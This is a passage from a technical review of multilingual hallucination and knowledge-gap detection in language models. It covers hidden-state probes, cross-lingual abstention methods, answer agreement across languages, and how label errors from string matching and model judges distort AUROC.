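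The kind of label can't be the main reason either, since both studies used correctness labels. But it may help explain why Xiao and colleagues got good results in Khmer and Lao, where a question's answerability is the same as in English but the model's accuracy probably isn't.

Datta and colleagues partly tested the effect of token position by averaging activations over up to ten answer tokens. For the three smaller models, the English-trained classifier's average AUROC across all three factual tasks and four target languages rose from 0.58 to 0.65. Classifiers trained on the target language also improved, from 0.79 to 0.83, so the loss from transfer shrank only from 0.21 to 0.18. Using the first token therefore explains little of that loss.

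The choice of layer is a more promising explanation. Datta and colleagues used only the last layer because Snyder and colleagues had found no benefit from using other layers, but that work was in English. Xiao and colleagues found that transfer worsened in the final layers. When they trained Llama 3.1 to translate questions from Khmer into Thai or from Lao into English, probe accuracy in the upper layers rose by more than 10 points, including in languages outside the training pair. This suggests that differences between languages in those layers interfere with transfer.

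Kyriakou and colleagues removed groups of three neighboring layers from their probe. Removing middle layers made the probe worse, while removing later ones sometimes improved it in new languages. But a probe that weighted all layers equally did about as well as the original, so including the last layers does little harm if the middle ones are also included.

The most direct test would be to repeat the experiment on Datta and colleagues' questions with probes at every layer, but nobody has done this. Their exam results show that the last layer isn't always a problem, because the English-trained classifier transferred well when answers began with the same four letters in every language.

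The effects of two other differences, the number of question wordings and the type of classifier, remain untested. Each factual task used a single question wording, so a classifier could learn clues that worked only for that task in that language. This would raise its score in the training language and make the loss in other languages look larger. A network with 256 hidden units can also fit such clues more easily than a linear probe.

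### The same test with six models

The model also makes a large difference, as Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) found with English and Arabic in *CrossHallu*. They used 772 TruthfulQA questions and their Arabic translations, and had GPT-4o label the answers. Their classifier used token probabilities and measures of how much the hidden states and attention patterns changed from layer to layer, all summarized over the whole answer, but not the hidden states themselves. The table gives the AUROC for each model.

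| Model | Arabic, trained on Arabic | Arabic, trained on English | English, trained on English | English, trained on Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Aya 23 8B | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| ALLaM 7B | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| SILMA 9B | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.44 |

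With the questions, features and classifier held constant, transfer into Arabic ranged from no loss in AUROC for Phi-4-mini to a below-chance AUROC for SILMA. The test had only 193 questions, so each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.05, which is far too small to explain a range from 0.43 to 0.78.

Alansari and colleagues attribute the weak transfer in ALLaM and SILMA to the models' focus on Arabic. Two models are too few to establish this, and they differ from the others in more than training data. The study also rescaled every feature separately in each language, much as mean shifting does, but this wasn't enough to produce good transfer in SILMA. Features based on hidden states were the most useful within one language, but only slightly more useful than the others across languages.

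These labels are also an imperfect measure of missing knowledge, because GPT-4o counted answers such as "I don't know" as correct. A model that lacked a fact and answered this way would get the same label as one that gave the right answer.

### Mixed Hindi and English

*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (Singh, 2026) reports the strongest transfer, but in an easier setting. Singh tested linear probes on Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English, made by replacing some Hindi content words with English ones. For three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, probes trained on English had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.94 on Hinglish, and probes trained on Hindi had AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.99. The higher scores for Hindi-trained probes aren't surprising, because the Hinglish sentences kept Hindi grammar and most of the original words.

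The prompt included a passage containing the answer, so the model did not have to recall it. To be labelled correct, an answer had to share enough words with the reference answer. Less than 1% of Mistral's Hindi answers met this standard, compared with 61% in English. Such a low figure suggests that many answers were marked wrong for a reason other than being false, perhaps because the model replied in English. If so, the probe may have detected the language of the answer instead of its truth. Singh cautions that AUROCs based on so few correct answers are unreliable.

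### Results in Bangla and Amharic

*MULTIHALUDET* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026) reports results in Bangla (Bengali) and Amharic, two languages with less training text. Its detector summarizes the hidden states at up to 32 layers with statistics such as their average size and spread, then combines the outputs of several classifiers. The table shows the AUROC on two question sets, each tested with a Mistral model and a Llama 2 model, both with 7 billion parameters.

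| Language | HaluEval, Mistral | HaluEval, Llama 2 | TriviaQA, Mistral | TriviaQA, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| French | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Bangla | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Amharic | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

The Bangla scores are far above the 0.53 to 0.64 that Datta and colleagues obtained on factual questions with a classifier trained on English, but the two tasks differ. Alvi and colleagues gave the model a question and an answer from the dataset, and the detector had to classify the answer as right or wrong. They translated the right and wrong answers from English and kept the English labels. The test therefore measures whether a detector can use the model's hidden states to distinguish supplied right answers from wrong ones, not whether the model would have answered correctly in Bangla.

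The answers may also contain clues to their origin. For TriviaQA, the right answers came from the dataset and the wrong ones from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. A detector could partly learn to recognize Gemma's style or the length of its answers, and these clues could remain after translation. Training a classifier on only the text of the answers would show how much they contribute to the detector's accuracy.

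Alvi and colleagues describe the results as evidence of transfer between languages, but they don't make clear whether they trained the classifier only on English. If it was also trained on Bengali and Amharic examples, its results should be compared with those of Datta and colleagues' classifiers trained on Bengali, which scored between 0.74 and 0.82 on factual questions, and most of the apparent disagreement over Bengali would disappear.

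## Checking one answer through several languages

A probe needs the model's hidden states, which most commercial services keep private. A developer who receives only text can still ask the model to check its answer in other languages, or ask it the same question in several languages and compare the answers. Both methods assume that the model may be able to use knowledge in one language that it can't use in another.

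### An answer, three reviews and a verdict

Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback*, made the first study of abstention across languages. They tested GPT-4, ChatGPT and Aya-13B, an open multilingual model, all of which newer models have since replaced. The questions came from machine translations of two English multiple-choice tests, one of general knowledge (M-MMLU) and one of common sense (M-Hellaswag). For a question in Bengali, the method works like this:

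1. The model answers the question.
2. The model writes a paragraph on whether the answer is correct in each of three related languages, here Hindi, Telugu and Nepali.
3. The model rereads the question and answer together with the three paragraphs, and judges the answer true or false. If the verdict is "false", the system abstains.

To find related languages, the researchers used Lang2vec, a database that describes each language by six vectors, covering such things as grammar, sounds, ancestry and location. For languages *ℓ* and *m*, they averaged the cosine similarity over the six attributes *a*:

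*s*(*ℓ*, *m*) = (1/6) Σ<sub>*a*</sub> (*v*<sub>*ℓ*,*a*</sub> · *v*<sub>*m*,*a*</sub>) / (‖*v*<sub>*ℓ*,*a*</sub>‖ ‖*v*<sub>*m*,*a*</sub>‖)

They call this average a distance and select the three languages with the lowest values. Taken literally, this would select the least similar languages. But in their published lists, the system mostly picked related languages, such as Malayalam, Marathi and Kannada for Tamil, though it matched Chinese with Arabic, Slovak and Danish.

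The table gives abstain accuracy (the share of questions on which the decision to answer or abstain was right), averaged over seven low-resource South Asian languages.

| Language of the feedback | Aya, M-MMLU | Aya, M-Hellaswag | GPT-4, M-MMLU | GPT-4, M-Hellaswag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three related languages | 63.5% | 57.7% | 67.8% | 59.2% |
| Three random languages | 58.3% | 55.1% | 63.1% | 45.7% |
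| English | 59.9% | 52.7% | 61.7% | 42.1% |
| Language of the question | 55.1% | 50.1% | 61.3% | 47.8% |

Using related languages gave the best results in all four columns and also beat nine existing methods. The largest gain over the best existing method was for GPT-4 on M-MMLU, from 62.1% to 67.8%, a relative gain of 9.2%. The existing method in that comparison translated the question into English and used the model's decision on the English version.

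Asking the model for a percentage worked badly. With Aya on M-MMLU, the method's abstain accuracy was 61.3% in high-resource languages and 48.6% in low-resource ones. In the low-resource languages, the model gave the same number, such as 0.8, for almost every question, so a threshold on that number would accept or reject nearly all the answers together.

It is less clear why related languages help. On M-MMLU in low-resource languages, ChatGPT's abstain accuracy was 44% with the standard choice of languages, below the 50% expected from random guessing, and 53% when the researchers chose languages by cultural group. They conclude that culture drives abstention, but the cultural group for Tamil, Marathi and Kannada consisted of Arabic, Hindi and Bengali. The gain may have come from ChatGPT writing better feedback in Arabic and Hindi than in Telugu or Malayalam.

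### What abstain accuracy rewards

The measure comes from an English-language study by the same group. In it, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*, considered three reasons for a model to abstain: the training data lacks the fact, the model's parameters don't encode it, or the answer would be wrong. They chose the third because wrong answers are what affect users, so their label is a correctness label. Each question has one of four outcomes:

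| | Answer is right | Answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System answers | *A* | *C* |
| System abstains | *B* | *D* |

Abstain accuracy is (*A* + *D*) / (*A* + *B* + *C* + *D*). A system that always abstains therefore scores one minus the model's question-answering accuracy.

The published scores for Aya on M-MMLU are enough to work out that accuracy. In low-resource languages, 44.7% of the answers the system let through were right, and among these answers, wrong ones outnumbered right ones by 2.9% of all questions. Together with the abstain accuracy of 63.5%, these figures give the following outcomes per 100 questions, which are approximate because the scores are averages over seven languages.

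| | Answer is right | Answer is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System answers | 12.3 | 15.2 | 27.5 |
| System abstains | 21.3 | 51.2 | 72.5 |
| Total | 33.6 | 66.4 | 100 |

Aya therefore answered about 34% of the questions correctly, and the published scores of two other methods give the same figure. A method that always abstained would have scored 66.4%, about three points more than feedback in related languages and more than any other method in the comparison. In high-resource languages, Aya was right about 41% of the time. Always abstaining would have scored about 59% there, and the feedback method scored 63.1%.

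Feedback is still more useful than always abstaining, since 45% of the answers it keeps are right, compared with 34% of all Aya's answers. But it is poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. It keeps 37% of the right answers and rejects 77% of the wrong ones, for an AUROC of 0.57. A threshold on Aya's token probabilities keeps 62% of the right answers and rejects 50% of the wrong ones, for an AUROC of 0.56. Feedback's abstain accuracy is nine points higher almost entirely because it abstains on 73% of questions, compared with the threshold's 46%, and most of Aya's answers are wrong.

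GPT-4's question-answering accuracy appears only in a chart, so its scores are harder to check this way. For a strong model, the baseline to beat among those that always give the same verdict is the one that never abstains.

### Feedback that is itself wrong

One published example is a Chinese question about what has taught us most about the structure of the Earth's core and mantle. The right answer is seismic waves, but the model chose deep drilling. The Arabic feedback supported drilling, the Slovak feedback discussed nuclear energy and gravity, and the Danish feedback recommended studying the magnetic field. The model abstained, which counts as a success, although none of the feedback mentioned seismic waves.

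The verdicts also vary between runs. Feng and colleagues generated the feedback three times for M-MMLU questions in six low-resource languages, and the model reached the same verdict all three times on only 71% to 84% of the questions.

Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *CausalAbstain*, argue that wrong feedback in some languages distorts the final verdict. They repeated the related-language method on M-MMLU, using Bengali, Telugu, Nepali and Kannada as the low-resource languages. In this test, the method's abstain accuracy was 66.0% with GPT-4o, 56.1% with Aya and 47.1% with ChatGPT.

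Their own method tries to use feedback only when it matters. The model judges its answer three times without feedback, then three times with feedback in each language. The method then measures two distances between sets of verdicts:

- **Direct effect**: how far the verdicts without feedback are from a coin toss.
- **Indirect effect**: how far the verdicts with feedback are from those without it.

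If the indirect effect is larger in any language, the method takes a majority vote over all the verdicts with feedback, and otherwise over the verdicts without feedback. The method scored 68.7% with GPT-4o, 56.1% with Aya and 55.5% with ChatGPT.

With an odd number of samples, however, the comparison can't change the outcome. If feedback turns a majority of "true" verdicts into a majority of "false" ones, it has moved them past an even split, so the indirect effect is larger and the method uses the feedback. If the feedback in every language leaves the majority unchanged, both votes give the same result. The method as defined is therefore equivalent to a majority vote over the verdicts with feedback.

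Sun and colleagues report that this simple vote scored 0.6 to 2.3 points lower on average than the full method, but the scores are identical in many languages. The remaining differences may come from separate samples or from responses that were neither "true" nor "false". The improvement with ChatGPT probably came from judging each piece of feedback separately and then voting, instead of giving the model all three at once.

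### Biased answers and scattered answers

Comparing newly generated answers in several languages requires no written feedback, but what it can reveal depends on why the answers differ. According to Piratla and colleagues, knowledge that a model can access in only one language should bias its answers in another, while uncertainty alone should scatter them around the same center.

A made-up example with three possible answers shows how to distinguish bias from uncertainty. The source language is the one in which the model learned the fact.

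| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Matches the source, one sample each | Matches the source, most common of many samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source language | 80% | 10% | 10% | | |
| Second language, uncertain | 40% | 30% | 30% | 38% | 100% |
| Second language, biased | 30% | 40% | 30% | 31% | 0% |

With one sample in each language, a model that is merely uncertain looks almost the same as one that is biased. With many samples, the most common answer in each language always matches the others if the model is merely uncertain and never does if it is biased.

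The account also predicts that a model which is very sure in the source language will be fairly sure in the second. Let *p* be the probability of the most common answer in the source language and *m* the number of possible answers. Let *γ* be the sharpness of the model's preferences in the second language relative to the source, where 1 means equally sharp. If there is no bias, the probability of the same answer in the second language is at least

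1 / (1 + (*m* − 1)<sup>1−*γ*</sup> ((1 − *p*)/*p*)<sup>*γ*</sup>)

With ten possible answers and *γ* = 0.5, this minimum is 0.77 when *p* is 0.99 but only 0.29 when *p* is 0.60.

The experiments supported uncertainty as the explanation. The distance between the averaged answers shrank steadily as the number of samples rose from one to ten, and the languages agreed more often on questions where the model was more confident in the source language. On ECLeKTic questions that ask for a year, accuracy in the source and target languages no longer differed by a statistically significant amount after averaging in three of four models.

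The estimate that about 90% of ECLeKTic questions show no bias is probably too high. The researchers averaged the answers from all eleven other languages before comparing them with the source, so a bias in one or two languages could disappear in the average. On questions about years, a model that knows only roughly when such institutions were founded may also give years scattered around the right one without having learned the exact year.

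Names account for much of the difficulty. When the researchers translated a question but left its names in the original language, Gemini 2.0 models recovered 60–70% of the accuracy they had lost. A model may therefore have stored a fact but fail to connect it with the name as spelled in the language of the question.

Adding five translations of the question to the prompt also raised scores on ECLeKTic, which are the percentage of questions answered correctly in both the source and the target language. GPT-5's score rose from 50.9 to 54.8 and DeepSeek-R1's from 23.7 to 35.7. The translations came from the dataset, but a deployed system would have to make its own. In a separate analysis where both languages were Hebrew or Indonesian, four of six models scored lower, GPT-5 by 15.6 points. Piratla and colleagues describe these smaller tests as consistent with the main results, but the Hebrew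 and Indonesian result is not. They also caution that the account won't apply to languages a model has barely seen, and ECLeKTic includes no language as poorly covered as Yorùbá.

### What other languages recover

Diskind and colleagues measured how many more facts a model can recall by working through other languages. They wrote the whole prompt in the query language and instructed the model to translate the question, answer it in another language and translate the answer back. Each attempt is a path. The table gives average accuracy on ECLeKTic over its 12 query languages.

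| Method | Final answer right | At least one path right |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer in the query language | 38.4% | |
| One path, reasoning in the query language | 44.6% | |
| One path through English | 47.6% | |
| One path through a language the model chooses | 53.1% | |
| 13 paths in the query language | 50.6% | 71.6% |
| 13 paths, each in a different fixed language | 54.0% | 79.3% |
| 13 paths, with the model choosing each time | 59.3% | 81.7% |

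Extra attempts explain part of the improvement, since 13 paths in the query language also beat a single one. But with the same number of paths, letting the model choose other languages added almost nine points. A single path through a chosen language did slightly better than 13 in the query language, with much less computation.

The last column overstates the model's knowledge because the model gets 13 chances to guess. Even so, on about 22% of the questions, the model produced the right answer on at least one of its 13 self-chosen paths but failed to select it.

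In one published example, using another language recovered the answer to an Italian question about where the Argentine lawyer Rubén Saúl Stiglitz studied law. Working through English, the model answered the University of Buenos Aires. When it chose the language itself, it picked Spanish and correctly answered the National University of La Plata.

### When agreement misleads

A majority vote would reject the correct answer, La Plata, if only Spanish and Portuguese led the model to it while English, German and Japanese led to Buenos Aires, the obvious guess for an Argentine lawyer. Diskind and colleagues tried a selection step designed to let an answer win even if only a few paths gave it. With the 13 fixed languages on ECLeKTic, it scored 54.0%, compared with 53.4% for a majority vote. The difference is within the margin of error, so choosing among the answers remains an unsolved problem.

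Agreement between languages is stronger evidence that an answer is right when the model's errors in those languages are independent. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time in each of three languages. If its errors are independent and spread evenly over six wrong answers, at least two languages agree on 52% of questions, and the shared answer is right 68% of the time. If every error is instead the same wrong answer, with accuracy in each language still 40%, at least two languages always agree, but the shared answer is right only 35% of the time.

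Language models make some of the same errors in different languages. GPT-5.5's results on INCLUDE-2.0 suggest that it tends to repeat a wrong choice when asked the same question in English. If a model tends to give the same wrong answer in every language, more samples and more languages will only strengthen the agreement.

Exploring other languages may make wrong answers more alike. On CLIKE, a test of facts that Wikipedia covers in every language tested, answers to the same question in two languages agreed 49.8% of the time when the model answered directly and 74.1% when it explored 13 fixed languages. Higher accuracy alone would have raised agreement to 68.1%. Two right answers nearly always agree, so much of the remaining six points probably comes from pairs of answers that are both wrong. Agreement between wrong answers makes the system more predictable, but it also makes agreement a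 poorer sign of correctness.

The checks in different languages also have to be run separately. When Diskind and colleagues had a model answer in two or more languages within one response, it kept its first answer in 99% of cases, so agreement between those answers does almost nothing to confirm them. The feedback method has a milder form of this weakness, because each reviewer sees the proposed answer before judging it.

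Disagreement can be more informative than agreement. Feng and colleagues used GPT-4 to classify how the three pieces of feedback in each set related to each other, and abstention decisions were most accurate when the pieces conflicted. But disagreement may also come from a bad translation. Piratla and colleagues found that a Chinese question had changed the name of the Rock Basement festival to "Rock Cellar". The model answered incorrectly until the researchers restored the original name.

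### Comparing models instead of answers

If one model makes the same error in every language, a different model might reveal it. *Ask a Local* (Creo, Cerezo-Costas and colleagues, 2025) compares small models that each specialize in one language. Its example is the false statement that the last Habsburg king of Spain was Philip II. Most models should give "Philip" a high probability, but a model trained on Spanish text should give it a low one, because its training text probably mentioned Charles II, who was the last Habsburg king.

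Surprise here means the perplexity of each word. A larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, estimates how relevant each specialist is to the question. The method uses these weights to compute a "local" surprise for each word, dominated by the relevant specialists, and a "foreign" surprise, dominated by the others. The word's score is then

*H* = *β* × (divergence of local from foreign surprise) + (1 − *β*) × (surprise of all the models together)

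Tuning on English data gave a *β* of about 0.5. The method flags words that score above a threshold, and Llama expands each flagged word into a complete phrase.

Creo and colleagues tested the method on answers in 14 languages. People had already marked the false parts of these answers. The paper's overlap measure divides the amount of text that both the method and the people marked as false by the amount that either marked. The overlap was around 0.3 in most languages, ranging from 0.13 in Mandarin to 0.42 in Italian. Marking every word as false also gives about 0.3, and other systems reach about 0.6. The method's scores still carried some information, because their rank correlation with the human markings was positive in every language, from 0.11 to 0.42. The tuned threshold was almost exactly the average score within an answer, so the method flags a large share of the words. This may be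 why it hardly improves on flagging all of them.

The specialists are also least useful when a statement is in one language and the knowledge needed to check it is mainly in the model for another. If the statement about Philip II were in Hindi, the Spanish model would have the relevant knowledge but might not be able to process the sentence, and the Hindi model might have little knowledge of Spanish kings. Translating the sentence into Spanish could help, but it would add translation errors and make it harder to locate the false words in the original.

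## Errors in the labels that detectors are tested against

A detector's test results depend on the labels as well as on the detector. If a Bengali answer is correct but its spelling differs from the reference answer, a simple rule will label it as wrong, and a detector that gave it a high score will seem to have made a mistake. Some researchers have had people check a sample of their labels, and these checks found more errors in other languages than in English. Most of the errors were correct answers labelled as wrong.

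### String matching

Datta and colleagues used a string-matching rule that accepts any answer containing the reference answer. In English, the rule typically fails when the reference answer also appears in the question. For example, when asked for the capital of Houghton County, which is Houghton, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model answered that Houghton County is in Michigan and that its county seat is Hancock. The rule accepted this wrong answer because it contains the word "Houghton".

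In the other languages, the rule mostly rejected right answers. The Llama model correctly gave Kingstown as the capital of a parish in Saint Vincent, but wrote the "s" and "t" as separate Bengali letters, while the reference joined them into one. In Hindi, it put the long vowel in "Vandalia" in a different syllable than the reference did. In German, it gave the capital of the Shaki Khanate as "Nukha (today Şəki)", but the reference answers included only German spellings such as "Scheki". Inflected names cause similar errors. For example, a Russian answer meaning "in Moscow" contains *Moskve*, which doesn't match the reference *Moskva*.

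To check the rule, a person judged 50 of the Llama model's answers for each task and language. The table shows how often the rule and the person agreed.

| Language | Capitals | Country | Official language | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 96% | 100% | 95% |
| German | 80% | 90% | 94% | 88% |
| Hindi | 80% | 96% | 92% | 89% |
| Bengali | 82% | 96% | 78% | 85% |
| Urdu | 80% | 94% | 96% | 90% |

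Datta and colleagues call this agreement high, at over 95% in English and over 88% in the other languages, but the errors are frequent enough to change the comparison between languages. The rule labelled 87% of the Llama model's answers to the official-language questions right in English and 40% in Bengali. If every Bengali disagreement was a right answer labelled wrong, the true Bengali figure would be about 62%, and the gap would shrink from 47 points to 25. On capitals, where the English errors tend to be wrong answers labelled right, the gap could shrink from 49 points to 21. These are the largest corrections consistent with a small sample. Still, Datta and colleagues contrast their stable detectors with a steep fall in accuracy, and some of that fall may only reflect fewer matching spellings.

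### Translated questions

Datta and colleagues, who included native speakers of Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, checked 600 question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4o-mini had translated and found about 90% correct. Accuracy ranged from 80% for Hindi questions about official languages to 96% for Urdu questions about capitals. Most of the errors were unusual spellings of names.

A misspelled name in a question may prevent the model from recognizing what it refers to, and one in the reference answer causes the matching rule to reject a correctly spelled answer. Translating a name as if it were an ordinary phrase is a worse error. Some of the translation systems that Datta and colleagues tried and rejected turned the company name Future Shop into the Hindi for "shop of the future". A wrong answer to a question containing that translation would not show that the model lacks knowledge.

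*Truth Knows No Language* compares professional translations of TruthfulQA with translations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Average truthfulness scores for the instruction-tuned models differed by no more than about one point in any language, and the paper concludes that machine translation is good enough to extend the test. Yet in a typical comparison, about 100 of the 817 questions received a different label. Often a synonym was enough to change the model's answer, so many of these labels were probably correct for the wording the model saw. Because a detector has to judge individual answers, its developers can't combine answers from one translation with labels from the other, even when the averages agree.

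### A language model as judge

Many researchers now use a language model to grade the tested model's answer as right or wrong, given the question and the reference answer. This grader can accept either spelling of Kingstown, but only if it is proficient enough in the language.

Kyriakou and colleagues checked their GPT-4.1 judges on 50 answers in each of six languages. Two native speakers labelled every answer, and the researchers dropped the 21 answers they disagreed on. The judges matched the native speakers' labels on 90.3% of the remaining 279. The published rates are enough to calculate how many errors of each kind the judges made. The last column gives Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

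| Language | Right answers | Of these, judged wrong | Wrong answers | Of these, judged right | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 21 | 3 | 27 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Spanish | 19 | 4 | 26 | 0 | 0.81 |
| French | 15 | 3 | 31 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Polish | 18 | 4 | 28 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Russian | 16 | 4 | 31 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Japanese | 13 | 5 | 34 | 1 | 0.65 |
| All | 102 | 23 | 177 | 4 | |

The judge therefore rejected 23% of the right answers but accepted only 2% of the wrong ones. Agreement was weakest in Japanese, where the judge rejected 5 of 13 right answers. With so few answers, the true rejection rate could be from about 14% to 68%, so the judge may be no worse in Japanese than in Russian. The overall figure makes the judge look somewhat better than it is, because the dropped answers were probably the hardest to judge.

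*Truth Knows No Language* compared automatic judges with human labels on 400 answers in each language. A judge based on Llama 2 and trained on English examples agreed with the human labels with a kappa of 0.71 in English but only 0.20 in Basque. A judge based on Gemma 2 and trained only on English reached 0.48 in Basque. When machine translations of the examples were added to its training data, it reached 0.60 in Basque and 0.74 in English, and was the best judge tested. A judge that works well in English can therefore be unreliable in a language with little training text, though training on translated examples helps.

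Researchers often don't check whether a model judge is accurate in each language it scores. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used model judges in multilingual settings. In 23 of them, the researchers compared the judge with people or known answers in at least one language, but not always in a language where the judge was likely to fail. Mendonca and colleagues, for instance, built a judge for five languages but checked it against people only in English. Three other papers used judges on low-resource languages without any such check, including one that scored answers in Yorùbá.

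The review also cites evidence that judges are inconsistent. Fu and Liu found an average Fleiss' kappa (the version of the measure for more than two raters) of only about 0.3 across 25 languages. Larger or more multilingual judges weren't reliably better. Hada and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to give high scores when people disagreed, especially in lower-resource languages and those with non-Latin scripts. By contrast, Kyriakou and colleagues' judge was too strict, perhaps because it had a reference answer to compare with.

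A judge can also follow its instructions and still produce the wrong label for detecting missing knowledge. Alansari and colleagues' judge, for example, counted "I don't know" as correct. TruthfulQA likewise counts "I have no comment" as truthful. Base models, which lack instruction tuning, gave uninformative answers more often in Spanish than in English. This partly explains why their average truthfulness was higher in Spanish (52%) than in English (46%).

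### How label errors change the AUROC

The contamination rates are *a*, the share of answers labelled right that are actually wrong, and *b*, the share of answers labelled wrong that are actually right. If label errors are unrelated to the detector's score, right answers labelled wrong have the same distribution of scores as other right answers, and wrong answers labelled right have the same distribution as other wrong answers.

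The observed AUROC compares answers by their labels, so if *A* is the true AUROC, there are four kinds of pair:

| Answer labelled right is really | Answer labelled wrong is really | Share of pairs | Chance that the first scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) | *A* |
| Right | Right | (1 − *a*)*b* | 0.5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | *a*(1 − *b*) | 0.5 |
| Wrong | Right | *ab* | 1 − *A* |

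Multiplying the last two columns, adding up the rows and subtracting 0.5 gives

observed AUROC − 0.5 = (*A* − 0.5) × [(1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) − *ab*] = (*A* − 0.5) × (1 − *a* − *b*)

The result also follows from a more general theorem in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019). That paper builds on *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (2015), which showed that a developer can use corrupted labels to train a classifier for the best AUROC without knowing the error rates.

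Take 100 right answers and 900 wrong ones. A judge rejects 30% of the right answers and accepts 2% of the wrong ones.

| | Labelled right | Labelled wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really right | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Really wrong | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| Total | 88 | 912 | 1,000 |

Here *a* is 18/88, or 0.205, and *b* is 30/912, or 0.033. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would appear to have

0.5 + 0.30 × (1 − 0.205 − 0.033) = 0.73

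The judge in this example labels 95% of the answers correctly, yet it removes almost a quarter of the detector's lead over chance.

The 18 wrong answers that the judge accepts lower the observed AUROC more than the 30 right answers it rejects. The observed AUROC would be 0.79 with only the 30 rejections and 0.75 with only the 18 acceptances. The 18 have more effect because they make up a fifth of the small group labelled right, while the 30 are few among the 912 labelled wrong. If 900 answers were right and 100 wrong, the rejected answers would matter far more. The same judge would then label 270 right answers wrong, almost three times the number of truly wrong answers given that label, and the observed AUROC would be only 0.58.

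If the label errors are unrelated to the detectors' scores, they don't change the ranking of two detectors tested on the same labels, because they reduce the amount by which each AUROC exceeds 0.5 by the same fraction. But that fraction can differ between languages. With the judge's error rates from the validation table and Qwen3's accuracy on the MKQA questions, a true AUROC of 0.80 would be measured as about 0.75 in English and 0.72 in Japanese. Label errors could therefore explain some of the apparent drop in detector performance in languages other than English.

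A researcher who knows *a* and *b* can also correct the score by dividing the observed difference from chance by 1 − *a* − *b*. Estimating *a* and *b* requires people to check answers from both groups, and a few dozen answers per language give only a rough correction.

### When the judge and the detector make the same mistakes

The formula fails if the label errors are related to the detector's scores. Suppose the detector in the example, again with a true AUROC of 0.80, ranks the 18 wrongly accepted answers above all the others. Each then counts as a success, and the observed AUROC rises to 0.85. If the detector correctly ranks those 18 at the bottom, each counts as a failure and the observed AUROC falls to 0.63. The same 48 label errors can therefore make a true AUROC of 0.80 appear as 0.63, 0.73 or 0.85.

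Two language models may well share mistakes. The review of model judges notes that they tend to overrate text from the same model, favor longer answers and sometimes rely on their own knowledge instead of the reference answer. If the judge and the detector are based on language models with the same misconception, both may accept the same false answer. *Truth Knows No Language* compared its Gemma judge with a Llama judge to check for bias toward a judge's own model family. The two judges' average scores were close and followed no clear pattern, but this doesn't rule out shared mistakes on individual answers.

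String matching can favor a detector in a similar way. If a model knows the capital but spells it differently each time, string matching may label its main answer wrong, and a detector that counts matching words will find little agreement among the samples. The detector then gets credit for identifying missing knowledge, although the model was only unsure of the spelling.

A trained detector is especially likely to reproduce errors in the test labels, because it learns from labels made the same way. Kyriakou and colleagues' results in Japanese may be an example. If the judge's errors in the validation sample were typical and unrelated to the detector's score, even a perfect detector would have an observed AUROC of about 0.86. The probe trained on Japanese scored 0.87. Either the judge is more accurate than the small sample suggests, or the probe has partly learned which answers the judge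 marks wrong. A larger set of human labels could settle this.

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, by Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, proves that a ranking learned from enough faulty labels can still be the best one for the true labels, even with some errors that depend on the individual item. This result applies to training, and a test on the same faulty labels can give the wrong AUROC.

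### Errors written by a language model

Researchers can avoid judging answers by having a language model insert errors into correct text. They then know each label in advance, and the method is cheap enough to use in hundreds of languages. However, as in Alvi and colleagues' test, the label describes a supplied text, not what the tested model knows.

The best evidence on how labels made by a language model compare with human ones comes from mFAVA, a dataset in 30 languages from *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025). GPT-4 wrote answers to 300 questions, then added false or unsupported statements and marked them. In five of the languages, people also marked the errors in the same answers, using a Wikipedia article and without seeing GPT-4's marks.

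The detector was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained on machine-translated examples of similar errors. Its input included the Wikipedia article, so the task was to compare two texts and required no knowledge of the facts. The table gives its F1 for identifying the false tokens.

| Language | GPT-4's marks | Human marks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 89.5 | 65.0 | 24.5 |
| Russian | 89.1 | 65.5 | 23.6 |
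| Turkish | 86.4 | 72.5 | 13.9 |
| Arabic | 82.5 | 61.6 | 20.9 |
| Chinese | 69.7 | 58.7 | 11.0 |

The detector's score was 19 points lower on average against the human marks than against GPT-4's labels. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues attribute this to the training data, whose errors also came from GPT-4. The detector had partly learned how GPT-4 makes and marks errors, so it shared the labels' mistakes. Some of the difference must come from the human marks, since the annotators agreed with GPT-4 more than with one another. But the dataset is also biased toward agreement with GPT-4, because for the 50 answers that all five annotators in a language had marked, the researchers kept the marks of the annotator who agreed most with GPT-4.

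The inserted errors weren't always convincing either. The annotators rated 41% of them as likely to fool a reader and 47% as unlikely to. Errors a model makes because it lacks a fact may be harder to notice.

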